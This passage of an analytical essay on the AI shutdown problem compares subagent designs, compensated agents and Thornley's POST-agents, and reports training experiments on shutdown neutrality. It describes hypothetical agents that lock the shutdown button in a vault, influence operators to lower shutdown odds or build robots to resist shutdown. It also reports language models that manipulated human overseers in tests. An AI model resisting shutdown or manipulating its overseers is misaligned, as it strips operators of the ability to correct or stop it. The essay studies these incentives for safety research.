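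One commenter worried that the subagents might settle this bet by building a successor that checks the button only in the first round and then pursues the winner's goal forever. The operators would rarely press the button that early, so the successor would almost always pursue U_N and eventually destroy the button. Someone replied that the basic model allows only one moment for pressing the button. To cover more than one, the proposal adds a subagent for each moment when the button could first be pressed.

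A bet with an outsider is harder for the subagents to agree on. In the contract that pays 1 without a press and costs 2.9 after one, the first subagent sees a gain of 1 and the second, if U_S counts money, sees a loss of 2.9. If they agree to maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities, the second subagent's share of the bargaining power becomes the branch weight w, and the agent scores actions just as Taylor's die design does. If that share is one quarter, the agent signs the contract even when the true chance of a press is 0.9. Wentworth acknowledges that the agent's apparent probability of a press would mostly reflect bargaining power rather than evidence.

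Wentworth and Lorell would probably give most of the power to the first subagent, so that people can see what the agent does when it mostly pursues U_N. This split makes bets against shutdown worse. If the second subagent's share is 1/100, the agent will risk up to 99 units to win 1. One reader doubted that designers could set the shares, because a subagent with a veto can hold out for an equal share.

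### Taylor's objection and the internal trader

Taylor pointed out that such an agent would bet heavily that the button's position has nothing to do with whether people press it, and would lose money to anyone who knew the two were connected. Her own design has the same fault. With either design, a bettor can even find contracts that the agent accepts at every w.

Suppose again that the operators want a press with probability 0.3 and that the button goes down 99 per cent of the time when they do, and never otherwise. A contract pays 10 if the button's position fails to match their wish and costs 1 if it matches. If both subagents value the stake equally, the sums are:

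- The first subagent assumes the button is up, so it expects a mismatch whenever the operators want a press: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = +2.3.
- The second assumes the button is down, so it expects a mismatch whenever they don't: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = +6.7.
- A mismatch really happens three times in a thousand: 0.003 × 10 − 0.997 × 1 = −0.967.

Both subagents want to sign, so neither the veto nor the division of power protects the agent.

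Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent, a trader that uses the true model of the world. It would not care what the agent does and would only try to make money in the agent's internal betting market. A ticket that pays 1 on a mismatch is worth 0.3 to the first subagent and 0.7 to the second, but the trader knows it is worth 0.003. The trader can sell them tickets until they run out of money or the price falls close to 0.003. If the agent then judged outside offers by its internal prices, it would turn the contract down.

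Wentworth did not know whether the trader would bring back a motive to influence the button, but there are reasons to expect that it would. A trader that has bet against a press gains if the button stays up, and its model, unlike the others', includes the agent's power over the button. If its winnings gave it any say in the agent's actions, it could use that to protect its bets. Denying it a say would not be enough, because if the trader makes the whole agent price every contract on the press at the true odds, Audere's proof applies, and the agent can't also be weakly indifferent.

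If the designers let the trader correct only the link between the button and its causes, and keep the weight on a press fixed, then an agent that plans by the resulting prices is the same as the fixed-weight agent that conditions on the press. Outcome pumps therefore work on it.

### The paperclip lottery

A commenter on the proposal described such a pump. Someone has entered the agent in a paperclip lottery, and winning would make the agent harder to shut down. There are three equally likely cases. The button goes down in the first and stays up in the second, and the utilities U_N and U_S are 0 in both. In the third, the agent wins and controls the button, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6. The subagents have to decide in advance what to do with the button if the agent wins.

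| Plan after a win | Average U_N over futures with the button up | Average U_S over futures with the button down |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 |

Both subagents prefer to leave the button up. The first gets a good outcome added to the futures it considers, and the second gets a bad one removed. They therefore agree on a plan that makes the button's position depend on the lottery.

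Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditioning where the proposal uses do(), and the commenter agreed. Under an intervention, the first subagent averages U_N over all three cases and gets 2 under either plan, while the second gets −2 under either. The objection therefore works against subagents that condition on the button, but not against the version that Wentworth and Lorell proposed.

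The same commenter then found a problem with the causal version. Neither subagent cares whether people can press the button, but both have bet everything on whether it is pressed. They would want it in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and away from people, who might cut the wires or stand in front of the camera. Wentworth wrote in reply to a related worry that the agent would tamper with the button's signal only to make it more accurate, but an accurate signal is of little use to operators who can't get into the vault.

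### Accepting the losses

Wentworth did not think Taylor's objection was necessarily fatal. He expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways, though he would rather avoid this and knew of no argument that it was necessary. Audere's proof shows that some inefficiency is necessary in bets on whether the button will be pressed, but not that an agent must also misjudge how well the button reflects people's wishes. Another participant took the stricter view that a solution to the shutdown problem shouldn't reduce the agent's abilities and that making bad bets does reduce them, which would mean the problem has no complete solution.

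If some loss is unavoidable, the designers can try to limit it, most obviously by forbidding contracts whose terms mention the button, a shutdown or the operators' wish for one. If the designers can enforce it, this rule stops the mismatch contract, the lender's shutdown fee and the dealer's arbitrage between two agents. It removes most of the profit that outsiders can make from knowing the agent's design, but it doesn't prevent losses from ordinary plans that work as bets.

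Suppose a plan saves $40,000 if the agent keeps working but loses $500,000 if someone shuts it down halfway, and the chance of a shutdown is 10 per cent. On average the plan loses 0.1 × $500,000 − 0.9 × $40,000 = $14,000. A compensated agent adopts it anyway, and a ban on contracts would not prevent this because the plan doesn't involve one.

The designers could instead charge the agent's budget when it adopts the plan. A compensated agent considers only the case where the button isn't pressed, so the right charge is p/(1 − p) times the cost of the mess, here about $55,600. With that charge, the agent adopts a plan exactly when an ordinary maximizer would, provided the agent can't affect p. But someone has to estimate the cost of the mess for every plan, including plans the agent understands better than its supervisors do.

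The charge also brings the original conflict back. If the charge follows the current chance of a shutdown, the agent can lower it by making a shutdown less likely. Cutting the chance to 5 per cent lowers the charge to about $26,300, which turns a plan the agent had to refuse into one worth about $13,700 to it. The agent would spend up to that amount on influencing its operators. If the designers freeze the charge at the 10 per cent level, the motive disappears, but the charge is wrong whenever the risk changes. If the true chance rises to 20 per cent, the agent might adopt a plan that loses almost $55,600 on average. That is still much less than the loss of almost $100,000 that could occur without any charge.

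Thornley's remedy for a reckless agent is to shut it down and retrain it, which limits the harm from most mistakes. The remedy works less well for bets against shutdown, because shutting the agent down makes it lose the bet, and the operators may not learn of the bet until then.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life ends when the agent receives the shutdown signal. He calls them POST-agents, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". He defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST-agent might always choose a short life with two coins over a short life with one, but choose at random between a short life with one coin and a long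 life with a thousand.

An agent in the world can rarely choose exactly how long it will live. Instead, it chooses between gambles, each of which gives every possible lifespan a nonzero probability. Thornley argues that any competent agent will see its options this way, because an agent that gave some lifespan a probability of zero might bet everything it has against that lifespan for no gain.

For gambles that allow the same lengths, he derives a rule called Neutrality, under which the agent chooses X over Y if X is better given at least one length and no worse given any other. In his example, an agent can allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

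| Action | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown gives more paperclips on average, but allowing it gives one more paperclip at either length, so the agent allows it. The derivation assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Thornley compares this to a customer who has no preference between the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel and so won't bribe the seller to bias it.

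Neutrality does not determine the choice when an option is better at one length and worse at another, as a bet on shutdown usually is. A stronger rule, Neutrality+, covers these cases. The agent adds up its expected utilities given each length, without weighting them by the lengths' probabilities, and chooses the option with the largest total. Thornley's derivation also assumes transitivity and a weak form of the independence axiom, a standard condition on how preferences carry over to mixtures of gambles.

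The sum needs a common scale for lives of different lengths, which the designers can set through training. For instance, they can make a dollar count the same in short and long lives by training the agent to be indifferent between two even gambles, one that earns the user $1 only if the life is short and one that earns $1 only if it is long.

### How the rule prices bets

With two lengths, the scale acts as a branch weight if an early press makes the life short and the agent's preferences count the stake at both lengths. If a unit in a short life counts s times as much as a unit in a long one, the short life has weight w = s/(1 + s). The rule gives these totals for the contract that pays 1 without an early press and costs 2.9 after one, and for the opposite contract.

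| Contract | Total if s = 1 | Total if s = 1/3 | True value at p = 0.05 | True value at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 long, −2.9 short | −1.9 | +0.03 | +0.805 | −2.51 |
| −1 long, +3.1 short | +2.1 | +0.03 | −0.795 | +2.69 |

With equal scales, the agent refuses the first contract and accepts the second, whatever the chance of an early press. Both choices are mistakes when that chance is 0.05. With s = 1/3, it accepts both contracts, like the agent that gives the pressed branch a fixed weight of 0.25.

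With equal scales, the agent's choices also depend on how finely the designers divide time. If there are ten possible lengths, and a contract pays 1 only if the agent reaches the last and costs l at any other, the total is 1 − 9l. The agent will risk no more than a ninth of a unit to win 1, even if it is 90 per cent likely to reach the end, which would justify risking up to 9. Designers can correct this by shrinking the scales for early shutdowns, but the smaller those scales are, the more the agent will risk on a bet that it won't be shut down early.

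The rule also applies to ordinary investments. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if no one shuts it down first. Earning now leaves the user with $1 whether or not the agent is shut down early, a total of $2 across the two cases. Investing leaves $0 or $3, a total of $3, so the agent invests. This is sensible in the example because the chance of an early shutdown is 1 per cent. But the agent would also invest if the chance were 99 per cent, even though investing would then be worth 3 cents on average, compared with $1 for earning now.

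With equal scales, the agent chooses in the war between Northland and Southland as an agent with a fixed weight of one half would. If a Northland victory stands for a long life and a Southland victory for a short one, the totals are 1 for NN and SS and 0.8 for NS and SN. The agent therefore chooses at random between NN and SS, which are each truly worth only 0.1.

Gaps in the agent's preferences don't prevent Audere's circle, which needs a definite preference at every step. All four actions allow both lengths, and Thornley notes that Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over gambles of that kind. The gaps matter in training, where the agent chooses between lives of different lengths, but they are gone by the time it faces a bet. The agent would have all four preferences in the circle even if the designers kept only Neutrality and let it use the true odds whenever a contract leaves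 those odds unchanged.

Because the rule conditions on length, it also allows outcome pumps. Thornley considers an agent that can build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf only if a coin toss brings good news. The robot raises the agent's total from 4.5 to about 5.3 by making good news more likely in its long lives. If the robot costs $1, the total falls to about 3.3 and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such costs to deter most of these schemes, but this agent would still pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

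### Training agents to choose lengths at random

One practical advantage of POST-agency over the two-subagent design is that people have already trained agents to behave this way. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on grids of up to five by five squares. An agent moves around collecting coins and shuts down after a fixed number of steps, but it can delay the shutdown by entering a particular square. In a typical grid, the agent can either reach a coin worth 2 without delaying shutdown, or delay shutdown and reach a coin worth 4.

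The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is 0.9, i is the number of the attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. An agent that chose the long life every time would find its reward on the last attempt cut to about a fifth. It does better by varying the length, and without a memory it can only do so by choosing at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage of lengths that offer more coins.

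The researchers used 976 grids for training, 96 for tuning and 200 new ones for the final test. They measured "usefulness" as the share of available coins an agent collects, given the length it chose, and "neutrality" as how randomly it chooses the length, which reaches 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. They compared the new reward with an ordinary one under two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C.

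| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The researchers were surprised that the agents with the new reward were more useful in the unfamiliar grids. They suggest that choosing at random keeps the agents from memorizing the training grids. The neutrality scores are well short of perfect. An agent that chose one of two lengths nearly four times in five would score about 0.75.

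Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 test cases, it chose the best short life 564 times and the best long life 436 times, and never a worse option. A model with ordinary training always chose the best long life. The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts in which they could gain more on average by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time, and the first model did so 47 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. A neutral model should never do so.

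A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test. In its 500 prompts, a model can make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score at every length. Training reduced the average probability of doing this from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Since Llama started below one half and moved further away from it, more randomness can't explain its change. But Llama also became less likely to influence the shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown more than to follow the rule.

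These tests don't measure how the models bet. A bet on shutdown is better at some lengths and worse at others, but in each kind of prompt, influencing the shutdown was either better at every length, worse at every length or no different.

### The tax-dodger

Thorstad compares POST-agents to the tax-dodger. For any given length of life, a POST-agent does best by collecting as many coins as it can in that time, so it does that without considering that it could live longer and collect more. In his example, an agent has two steps to live and can add three more by pressing a button. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the extra steps would bring. If the short life yields one coin and the long one a thousand, it averages 500.5 coins instead of 1,000, and the loss grows without limit as the long life yields more coins.

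Thornley had answered this kind of objection before Thorstad made it. His answer uses a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you find the windshield intact or smashed, you would rather not have paid. Yet you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley points out that this depends on your preferring to pay and have an intact windshield over not paying and having a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't giving up anything it wants.

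That answer means the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standard, and the compensated agent's correction term has much the same effect. But the agent's users would still rather have the thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues concede that this makes their measure of usefulness differ from the ordinary one. Thorstad thinks that whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete.

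An agent making a side bet on shutdown ignores the odds of shutdown. It isn't overlooking its influence over those odds, because it has none. It is less like the tax-dodger than like a driver who will pay the same premium for theft insurance in a village with little theft as in a city where thieves take one car in ten.
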